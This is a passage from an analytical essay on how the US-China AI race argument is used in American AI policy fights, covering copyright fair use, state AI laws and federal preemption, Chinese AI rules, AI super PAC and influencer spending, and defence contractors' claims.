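The claim that Chinese firms would escape the bill was weaker still. In January 2022 senators amended it to cover platforms with a billion users worldwide, which would have included TikTok. Chinese regulators were also pursuing their country's technology companies, and had fined Alibaba $2.8 billion in April 2021 for abusing its market power. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites the legal scholar Angela Zhang's argument that Beijing used this campaign to push big technology companies towards AI and driverless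 cars. The officials' defenders could answer that the crackdown frightened investors and that Beijing later eased it.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by 16 votes to 6, but Chuck Schumer, who controlled the Senate's timetable, never called a vote. The bill died, as the companies wanted, when that Congress ended in January 2023. It is unclear how much the China argument contributed, because the industry also spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and some Democrats worried that the bill would make it harder to moderate content.

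### Copyright

American law allows people to copy copyrighted work without permission if the use is fair. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. Training a language model involves copying millions of works, and by March 2025 *The New York Times* and many authors were suing OpenAI for copying theirs.

In his submission to the White House that month, Lehane complained of "copyright arbitrage". He argued that Chinese developers would ignore other countries' copyright and probably already had all the same data, so a strict American rule would handicap American laboratories and do little for authors. He wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers have "unfettered access to data" and American companies lose fair use.

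His requests were milder than that sentence and didn't include a new statute. He wanted officials to stop other countries from imposing their copyright rules on American firms, to release more government data, and to follow lawsuits, "weighing in where fundamental, pro-innovation principles are at risk". In other words, he wanted the government to support AI companies in cases like the ones against OpenAI.

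Google also asked the White House to protect fair use, on the more practical ground that negotiations with data owners are long and unpredictable. More than 400 actors, musicians and film-makers replied in an open letter that month, arguing that such rich companies could negotiate licences like everyone else, and that America's creative industries were also a source of its strength abroad.

AI companies could still pay for data if they lost fair use, but Lehane equates losing fair use with losing the data. OpenAI had already bought licences from the Associated Press and News Corp, among others. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over about 500,000 pirated books, or some $3,000 a book. A court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026). OpenAI's spending commitments of $1.4 trillion are more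 than 900 times the size of that settlement.

The comparison makes the authors' case look stronger than it is, because Anthropic was paying for piracy, not a market price for training. Models also learn from billions of web pages, and nobody could find all the owners, let alone agree terms with them. A strict rule would therefore leave American companies with less data, however much they were willing to spend. Lehane was right that this would hurt them, but he gave no evidence that it would end the race.

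Lehane was also mostly right that Chinese developers have "unfettered" access to training data. Chinese rules from 2023 do require developers to respect intellectual property in training. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held an AI company liable for generating pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, but awarded only 10,000 yuan, about $1,400. Later that year courts in Hangzhou held a platform liable for helping users make Ultraman images, but took a tolerant view of training itself. Both cases predate Lehane's submission and show that access was not quite unfettered, but none of the courts stopped anyone from training on protected work.

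American courts have since ruled partly in favor of each side. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, largely because the authors suing it had made the wrong arguments. He called it "ridiculous" to suggest that rulings against the companies would stop the technology. He reasoned that if they needed the books as badly as they said, they would find a way to pay. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) stresses that both decisions depended on the facts of each case.

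In March 2026 Ross Intelligence, a defunct start-up, told an appeals court that fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026). Ross had used material derived from Thomson Reuters' summaries of court decisions to build a rival legal search tool. It lost on 29 September, in what Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes as the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

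By Mills's account, the court held that training is not fair use where a market for licences exists or is emerging. That would be awkward for OpenAI, because every licence it buys is evidence of such a market. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, predictably sees the ruling as a threat to generative AI defendants in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026). But the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* points out. The wider question of whether AI training is fair use was still open in early November, according to Williams (2026) in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*.

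Trump adopted the companies' reasoning when he launched the Action Plan in July 2025. He said that an AI company couldn't be expected to pay for every article and book, and that China wasn't doing so, but the plan did not address copyright.

### State AI laws from SB 1047 to the moratorium

In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a safety bill for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued them over catastrophes such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage.

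The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, was among the loudest opponents of SB 1047. It argued that the bill would burden start-ups and discourage companies from releasing open models, which anyone can download and adapt. The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen had written in 2023 that the greatest risk of AI was that China would achieve global dominance and the West would not. The firm later funded election campaigns for preemption, which means overriding state AI laws with a federal law or policy.

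Few start-ups spend $100 million on training a model, so the bill would have placed little direct burden on them. The argument about open models was stronger, because American start-ups might have built on Chinese models if Meta had stopped releasing its own for fear of lawsuits. The bill never became law, but many later built on Chinese models anyway.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their cost and scale rather than by how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, a weaker law that still requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

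In his March 2025 submission, Lehane complained of "781 and counting" state AI bills that year. He argued that they helped China because states could enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. He proposed that companies that voluntarily shared information with the federal government be protected from liability and from state rules on the security of the most advanced models. The only example he named was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed almost six months earlier.

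The count of 781 bills exaggerates the burden, since most fail. States adopted about 100 AI measures in 2025, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures, many of them about matters such as deepfakes or the government's own use of AI. A company that operates nationwide may still face dozens of different requirements and can reasonably object to them, but that objection does not depend on competition with China.

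Lehane added in a footnote that preemption would require an act of Congress. Soon afterwards, in May 2025, the House approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of Trump's budget bill. Abiri recounts that supporters warned America would lose the AI arms race to China without it. Senator Ted Cruz, who had held a hearing that month called "Winning the AI Race", then tied a version of the moratorium to federal broadband money.

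On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Many Republican governors and attorneys general had objected to it, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians. Many of the senators who voted to remove it believed that America was racing China, but they wouldn't give up their states' laws for the sake of that race.

### Preemption without Congress

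Republicans tried again that November to preempt state AI laws (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). Trump warned that China would easily catch up unless the United States had a single federal standard. When this attempt also failed, he signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. California had the most to lose because it had passed more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

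The attorney general created the task force in January with a Justice Department memo that quoted the president's policy of sustaining America's "global AI dominance". But officials have publicly defended its work on other grounds. In April 2026 the department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. The officials quoted in Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) attacked "woke DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion) and did not mention China.

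In August the department also supported xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on software that makes fake nude pictures of real people (Constantin 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). xAI argued that the ban violated free speech. A judge refused to suspend the law in September, mainly because the company had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI appealed (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). Whatever the merits of the free-speech claim, a ban on fake nudes has no plausible effect on the contest with China. Trump justified his order by that contest, but his administration has used its powers and influence on matters well outside it.

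The pressure may have had some effect. In May, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one that relies mainly on notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". But Colorado's legislators had already postponed the original law under pressure from businesses in the state, so the lawsuit was at most part of the reason.

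Other states kept legislating, ABC News reported in June (*Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging*, 2026). In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override laws like Colorado's original one. EPIC replied that the commission has no such power.

A compromise draft in June from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have overridden some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project objects that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Under a federal ceiling, states may not add stricter rules, as they may when federal law sets only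 a minimum.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. In return, the largest developers would face federal duties in the same areas. A summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) also describes emergency orders restricting a dangerous model, with fines of up to $10 million a day for each violation. Obernolte said the bill would keep America "the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Supporters of a ten-year ban on state regulation had made the same appeal to leadership, but this bill would also regulate AI companies.

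By December 2026 the bill had not become law, and preemption still rested on an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement. On 19 November Trahan published a version that would let stricter state laws stand. Democrats take control of the House in January (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026), which makes a law of this kind more likely. Companies that wanted a single set of rules would then have to follow both the federal law and California's.

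### What China requires of its own companies

Since August 2023, Chinese companies that offer the public a chatbot capable of influencing public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. Under a 2024 technical standard for these assessments, developers should reject any source of training data if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or harmful, including political content the Communist Party forbids. They must also test the model on at least 500 questions it ought to refuse and show that it refuses at least 95% of them. By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered. No American federal law requires a chatbot to get this kind of approval before release.

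A second rule, in force since September 2025, requires services to put visible labels on AI-generated text, images, sound and video where the public might be misled. The services must also embed a hidden marker in the file.

China regulates its AI companies, so politicians are wrong to oppose American regulation in general on the grounds that Chinese companies face none. More specific complaints have more merit. The 2023 rules do not cover research or products that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so a laboratory can train a model for months before they apply. The rules are also mainly about political content, and a company can pass a censorship test without spending anything on preventing a catastrophe. Beijing can also relax enforcement whenever it likes, and an American company facing a lawsuit cannot count on similar leniency. Whether a particular American law is a handicap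 depends on what Chinese companies must do about the same problem.

### Does deregulation buy security?

Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race and asks whether deregulation would help win it. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that it would. He argues that this belief depends on three assumptions: that a lead gained through speed will last, that regulation seriously slows innovation, and that the extra speed adds more to national security than the lost safeguards take away.

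In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri rejects all three. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so he sees little sense in giving up lasting safeguards for such a brief advantage. He argues that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty about liability, and that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD" rather than killing the car industry. He expects deregulation to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term and biological weapons easier later. In the long run, he fears that competing states will deploy AGI they can't control. He concludes that if each country drops its safeguards to get ahead, neither gains a lasting lead and both are in more danger.

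The evidence on innovation is more mixed than Abiri suggests. One review he cites found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness, which supports the view that good rules do firms little harm, but not that they make firms more competitive. By contrast, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* that Europe's data protection law drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the arrival of new ones. Some of those apps may have deserved to go, but the law clearly did some harm.

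The best reply to Abiri is that if the American lead is only a few months, as his own evidence suggests, a delay of a few months is enough to lose it. A brief lead could also be decisive if AI begins to speed up AI research. Abiri's figures predate any such acceleration, so they can't rule this out.

But this reply depends on the strong race claim, because if only the weak one is true, a three-week delay means little more than some lost sales. And if the strong claim is true, a country still gains nothing by reaching superintelligence first and then losing control of it, so rules on testing become more valuable just when speed matters most. Even Dario Amodei, who wants democracies to get to AGI first, opposed the ten-year moratorium in *The New York Times* in June 2025, calling it "far too blunt an instrument". He preferred a federal requirement that developers publish how they test their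 models for dangerous abilities.

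## Paying to spread the message: super PACs, nonprofits and influencers

After the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, people on both sides put money into the next elections. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats before the November 2026 midterms, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The best-known network, Leading the Future, names China in its mission statement, but its advertisements were mostly about other things.

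### How a super PAC and a nonprofit divide the work

A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it gives nothing to candidates and does not plan its advertising with them. It must disclose its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Under American tax law, a type of nonprofit called a 501(c)(4) may also spend on politics if politics is not its main purpose, and it can keep its donors' names secret. Critics call such a nonprofit a dark-money group.

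Suppose an investor wants to spend $10 million to change AI law. If she gives the money to a super PAC, anyone can look up her name, the date and the amount. If she gives it to a nonprofit, the public sees only a total in a tax return, often more than a year later. The nonprofit can then give the money to a super PAC, which lists the nonprofit as the donor.

Leading the Future uses both forms. Its super PAC works on elections, while a nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, runs advertisements about legislation and does not have to name its donors, as Axios explained in *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) before the nonprofit's first campaign. Two more super PACs, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans, do much of the spending on candidates.

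Many of the people involved used to work for one Republican consulting firm, Targeted Victory, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight*. Zac Moffatt, who co-founded the firm, runs Leading the Future with Josh Vlasto, a former aide to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer. Vlasto also speaks for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Chris Lehane of OpenAI helped establish both Fairshake and Leading the Future, according to *I'm launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics* by Molly White, an independent researcher who tracks the AI and cryptocurrency industries' political money and is very critical of both industries.

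Super PACs must also report whom they pay. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter rules on political money, complained to the FEC that American Mission and Think Big were hiding their payees. Each had sent more than 90% of its spending to two Delaware corporations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). Both corporations were registered on the same day, with mail centres as their addresses. By late October the network had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept. If the complaint is right, the filings show how much the committees spent on each candidate but not which consultants and advertising firms received the money.

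### Leading the Future

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future from its launch in August 2025. In a press release quoted by Fortune (2025), the network promised to fight any policy that would hold back innovation, help China "gain global AI superiority" or keep people from sharing in AI's benefits. In practice, it wants a single set of light national AI rules to replace state laws.

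Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, and the investor Ron Conway contributed as well. In April 2026 the network announced that it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That total includes affiliated groups and money that donors had promised but not yet paid. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported that Leading the Future had actually raised a little over $75 million by June.

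The network's leaders present China to journalists as one theme among several. Vlasto said in May that its candidates would support a national framework that "creates jobs for American workers, wins the race against China", and protects children and other users, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026). In Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, he lists privacy, child safety and new jobs, then asks whether people would rather have the United States or China in control of all that. His question leaves out the possibility that American states could regulate American companies, which the network was spending money to prevent.

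### What voters saw

Voters heard much less about China or AI. In Texas, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican running for the House. It called him a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned his support for technology investment to "defeat China", but did not mention AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that most advertisements by AI super PACs in the state did not mention AI explicitly. One for Jessica Steinmann, another Republican, promised that she would "promote and advance American innovation", support the police and make life more affordable.

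The same network said opposite things to different voters. Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns for *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* and found that Think Big praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA". In New York, an affiliate of Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator, for having worked at Palantir while it supplied software to the immigration police. Wright pointed out in a CNN report that Lonsdale, one of the network's donors, co-founded Palantir.

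The consultants evidently chose whatever they thought would move each audience, using China for Republican primary voters in Texas and immigration raids for Democrats in Manhattan. Bores had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, a New York law that requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish their safeguards. An early advertisement against him did discuss AI policy, with a warning about a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules, but its theme was innovation, not China.

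The candidates often talked about China themselves. Steinmann's website called for less regulation to ensure American dominance in AI over China. Jace Yarbrough, a Texas Republican whom American Mission supported with almost $130,000, told The Texas Tribune that if Americans tied their own hands on energy, "that gives China the advantage". A super PAC that helps elect such candidates puts more advocates of the race narrative in Congress, even if its advertisements are about crime and prices.

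### The influencer campaign

In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in *WIRED* that the nonprofit Build American AI was behind a campaign to pay social media influencers to promote American AI and warn about China's. The campaign encouraged them to discuss what Chinese progress might mean for American jobs, data privacy and national security, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. One sample script ended, "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" *The Influence Machine*, a commentary that quotes the script, adds that the campaign wanted creators with "left-of-center" audiences, especially those who made lifestyle and family videos for left-leaning women.

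This was a sensible group to target. That month, Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026) noted that Leading the Future had done better in Republican primaries than in Democratic ones. Left-leaning viewers were unlikely to trust a message from Trump's allies in the technology industry, but they might trust a woman whose recipes they already followed, and the videos did not disclose who was paying her.

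American consumer-protection rules require influencers to disclose when a company has paid them to praise its product. The FEC has declined to impose a similar duty on people who are paid for political posts, and a video that names no candidate is mostly outside its authority. The secrecy may therefore have been legal, but it deprived viewers of information they needed to judge the message. In Yandle's terms, the investors were bootleggers who had hired people to sound like Baptists. Viewers who know that investors in American AI companies are paying for a warning about Chinese AI can take that interest into account, but without that knowledge, the same warning from a lifestyle creator sounds like the opinion of a person with nothing to gain.

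None of this makes the warnings false. DeepSeek, for instance, states in its privacy policy that it stores users' data in China. But Build American AI gave its opponents a good argument. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) called the campaign deceptive, and People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) used it as evidence that Americans were hyping a Chinese threat.

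### Meta's older version

Meta had tried this approach before the AI boom. In 2020 the company, then called Facebook, helped set up the American Edge Project, a nonprofit that campaigned against new regulation of technology companies. *The Washington Post* reported in 2022 that Facebook had supplied the group's initial money and that the group had enlisted small-business and minority organisations to make its case in local newspapers. The group also ran advertisements telling viewers that the antitrust bills then before Congress would help China. It later argued that America needed to lead in open models to stay ahead of China, at a time when Meta was the largest American company releasing them.

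Meta now spends on elections more openly, and mainly in the states. It launched a super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, in September 2025 and pays for others in Texas and California. One of them spent more than $1.2 million on state primaries in Texas, where Meta owns data-centre campuses and politicians are arguing about how much water data centres use. Google and Meta also fund another committee for California's legislative elections. State legislators do not control chip exports or defence budgets, but they can regulate chatbots and data centres, so a company has good reason to want their support regardless of competition with China.

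### The safety side

Public First, the main rival to Leading the Future, wants stronger safeguards and opposes overriding state laws without adequate federal ones. Like Leading the Future, it has a super PAC for each party (Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans) and a nonprofit, Public First Action. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the nonprofit in February 2026. By the end of June the nonprofit had raised more than $80 million, with nothing further from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). About $60 million had therefore come from donors whom Public First Action does not have to name, although the group wants AI companies to be more open.

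*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an Intercept investigation (Sledge, 2026), reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending Anthropic's money on elections. The condition matters less than it appears to, because a group that has $20 million from one donor for research and advocacy can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also personally gave Public First $1 million.

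Public First's side also uses the China argument, but for a different policy. One of its first advertisements supported Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who wants to restrict adversaries' access to AI chips, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). In Texas it supported the Democrat Colin Allred. According to The Texas Tribune's summary, his campaign site proposed export controls "to win the AI race with China" and a federal framework that would leave state laws in place. It also backed Alex Mealer, a Republican who wanted American dominance over China and uniform national rules. Public First's co-founder Brad Carson puts children and jobs before national security when he discusses the risks of AI in Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*.

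Both networks can therefore support people who believe in the race narrative. Leading the Future's candidates tend to conclude that America should regulate less, while some of Public First's conclude that it should sell China fewer chips. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in export controls, since they hold back its Chinese competitors. White argues that Anthropic's safety campaign often serves to disadvantage rivals. But the rules Anthropic supports would also bind Anthropic itself, and joining Leading the Future would have been cheaper for a company that cared only about its costs.

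The Campaign Legal Center's case study *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (29 September 2026) found that AI companies and people such as Altman, Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz had given more than $180 million to super PACs and dark-money groups before the midterms. This is much more than the $79 million that reached congressional races because it counts donations to the groups, which could also spend the money on state elections, issue advertising, staff or the next campaign. The total covers both sides of the regulation debate, including Anthropic's money, so the full $180 million can't be counted as spending against regulation, or as spending on the race narrative.

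### A change of tactics

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent considerably more supporting him. Bores lost the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat to Micah Lasher in June.

After that the networks became more cautious. Using FEC records and independent ratings of the seats, Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. He attributes this to public anger about data centres and jobs, which made the industry's support a liability for candidates. That is probably part of the reason, but super PACs that want allies in Congress also have a good reason to concentrate on primaries. In a district that always elects Republicans, the primary decides who wins the seat. Fewer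 people vote in it, so an advertising budget goes further, and the winner may hold the seat for decades.

Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Its largest spending on a close race was in South Carolina, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Stan reports that in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes this partly to opposition to data centres.

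Leading the Future still had just over $20 million in the bank. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Win rates are a poor guide to a super PAC's effect on elections, because it can reach almost any rate it likes by giving small sums to people who are going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake had a success rate of about 92% overall but won only 10 of the 18 competitive races. In the other 74, its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, and it won them all. Gifts to favourites aren't necessarily wasted, since a legislator may remember who supported her, but they don't show that the money changed the result.

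### Did the China message persuade anyone?

We can't tell from the election whether the message wins votes, because the networks seldom put it to voters. The best way to find out would be an experiment in which some people see an advertisement about China, others see one about jobs, and a third group sees neither. Campaign consultants run such tests privately. Their choice of "MAGA warrior" and immigration raids over AI suggests they did not expect the AI race to win many votes, except perhaps as a short reference to China in a Republican primary.

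Public polling is consistent with this. In a 2025 Gallup poll for the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded after his AI commission closed, four in five Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Only about one in ten preferred maximum speed with fewer rules. Gallup did not name China in the question, and a good advertisement might shift some of the answers. More recently, according to the Campaign Legal Center's case study, Gallup found that 70% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area, though opponents may still want their country to lead in AI.

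The message may matter more to legislators. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice told The Texas Tribune that policymakers would probably listen to an industry that had spent so much, and might be afraid to anger it. In Michigan Public's report, White said similarly that the winning side in the Bores race could use its victory to threaten other candidates. A politician who gives in to such a threat needs a respectable reason to offer voters, and competition with China is one. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia also spent a combined $50.9 million lobbying Congress in 2025.

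Spending records don't show which bills legislators were too afraid to introduce, and even in the visible cases they don't settle what effect the money had. Shortly after the advertisements against Bores began in late 2025, Transformer reported that New York's governor was considering a weaker version of his RAISE Act. The advertisements may have influenced her, but companies were also lobbying her directly. Bores lost his primary to Lasher, who had millions of dollars in outside support from other groups and also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future kept Bores out of Congress, but Lasher may prove to be a critic with similar views.

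We can learn even less from the records about what donors believe. Lonsdale's money helped pay for an advertisement that criticized Palantir's work for the immigration police, but that does not mean he objects to the work. Similarly, "defeat China" in an advertisement for Gober is poor evidence that Andreessen or Brockman fears China. Gifts of $25 million do show that the donors badly want something, and the network's consistent support for a national framework suggests that they want that framework. But an investor could have given that much because he sincerely feared a Chinese victory or only because he wanted fewer state laws.

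## Defence firms, the Pentagon and the language of an AI war

The Pentagon officially treats competition with China as a reason for its purchases. The Biden administration's 2022 defence strategy called China the "pacing challenge", the rival against which the armed forces should measure themselves. A company that sells AI to the military therefore has good reason to present its product as a way to compete with China, whether or not its managers believe there is an AI race.

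### From a threat to a contract

A military threat leads to a contract in four stages. Officials first write a strategy that ranks threats. The armed services and defence agencies then draw up a budget request, which the president sends to Congress for the fiscal year beginning in October. Congress decides how much to appropriate, often more or less than the president requested. Finally, a contracting office chooses a supplier, normally through a competition, and obligates the money, which legally commits the government to pay.

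Contractors can make their case while the government is still forming its plans. Scale AI's *The U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) says that many of the plan's pillars "closely reflect" the recommendations the company sent to the White House. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril, is leading a 120-day Pentagon study of future warfare with Elon Musk and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich, according to Bot Mutiny's *Hegseth's Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Luckey and Musk both own large stakes in companies that could supply whatever the study recommends.

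While the services prepare their requests, companies brief officers and demonstrate prototypes. Once a request reaches Congress, executives testify and lobbyists visit the members who decide on funding. Finally, the companies bid against each other, unless an agency buys from one without a competition. In August 2026 the Pentagon awarded Palantir, which makes software for combining and analysing data, up to $244 million of work without a competition. *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (Wakeman, 2026) reports that officials ordered agencies to find uses for the software, but that their memo left out the justifications required for buying without competition. Federal rules let an agency skip the competition when its need is urgent enough, so a supplier can gain if officials feel they are in a race.

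Officials can't simply stop listening to the companies that want to sell them AI, because those companies often employ the people who know best what the models can do. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* points out that most breakthroughs in AI come from industry, whereas governments led the work on nuclear weapons.

### Scale AI and the claim about Chinese spending

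Scale AI began by paying people to label the images and text from which AI systems learn. It later also sold data preparation and testing to the armed forces. On 18 July 2023 its founder, Alexandr Wang, testified before a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee. The official hearing record, *Man and Machine* (2023), includes his essay "The AI War and How to Win It".

Wang told the subcommittee that China was "on track to spend roughly three times the U.S. government on AI" that year, according to *AI*, an article from AFCEA, an association of military communications specialists. TIME reported the claim without the word "government", as a comparison between China and the United States. That version was false, because private investors put about $67 billion into American AI companies in 2023 and about $8 billion into Chinese ones, according to Stanford University's AI Index.

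Wang's actual claim is harder to check, because Beijing publishes no total for its AI spending and much of the money comes from local governments and state-backed funds. Researchers at Georgetown University estimated in 2021 that China's army was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI. The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI in 2023. Both figures depend heavily on what counts as AI, but they don't indicate a threefold gap between the two militaries.

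Defense One (2023) quotes Wang as telling the same hearing that China's army spent 1% to 2% of its budget on AI, and the Pentagon only 0.1% to 0.2%. His American figure was about right, since the $1.8 billion requested for AI was 0.2% of the Pentagon's request that year. China's official defence budget was about $225 billion, so his percentages would put its military AI spending at between $2.3 billion and $4.5 billion, at most two and a half times the American figure. Many analysts believe that China spends more on its military than it admits, which would bring the ratio nearer to three. Wang's claim was possible, but he stated it with more confidence than the evidence allowed.

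Wang gave a larger multiple in January 2025. In a letter on Scale AI's website, which accompanied his newspaper advertisement about the "AI War", he wrote that China's government outspent America's "by about 10 times on AI implementation and adoption". He gave no source. His two percentages from 2023 differ by a factor of ten, so he may have treated a ratio of budget shares as a ratio of dollars. If so, he did not account for the Pentagon's budget being nearly four times China's official one.

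Three of the five steps Wang recommended in the letter matched things that Scale sold, though he may well have believed in all five. He wanted the government to divide its AI spending more like technology companies do, with about 30% going to data, every federal agency to get its data ready for AI by 2027, and a federal standards body to work out how to test the most advanced models. The other two steps, cheaper energy and a task force on the workforce, would have helped Scale no more than the rest of the industry.

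The dates of Scale's contracts do not show that the warnings won it business. Its best-known defence deal dates from January 2022, a year and a half before the testimony, and the $249 million Transformer reports for it was a ceiling on what agencies could order. After the advertisement, Scale won a $99 million Army research contract in August 2025 and an agreement the next month worth up to $100 million with the Pentagon's AI office. These are substantial, but Scale was already an established supplier and might have won them without the warnings. Far more money came from Meta, which paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company in June 2025 and hired Wang.

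### Palantir and Anduril

Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, says that either the West or its adversaries, China and Russia, will own AI. "We have to dominate and set the rule of law," Transformer quotes him as saying. Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of Anduril, talks more about weapons. He opened a TED talk in April 2025 with an imaginary Chinese invasion of Taiwan in which American forces ran out of munitions, then argued for mass-produced autonomous weapons of the kind Anduril makes.

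News reports about both companies tend to quote contract ceilings, which can mislead. A ceiling is the most the government may order over the life of a contract. The government usually has to buy only a small minimum, and it obligates money as it places each order. In August 2025 the Army signed an agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The agreement replaced 75 existing contracts, so part of the $10 billion was business Palantir already had.

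Anduril's contract ceilings are larger still. Robotics Press' *Pentagon's $54B Autonomous Warfare Bet* (2026) lists a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion for Lattice, Anduril's software for linking sensors and weapons. In October 2026 the Army added a five-year contract worth up to $1.8 billion to extend a Lattice-based command system to more units (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). If the Army ordered the maximum under both, Anduril would receive about $2.4 billion a year, compared with total revenue of about $1 billion in 2024.

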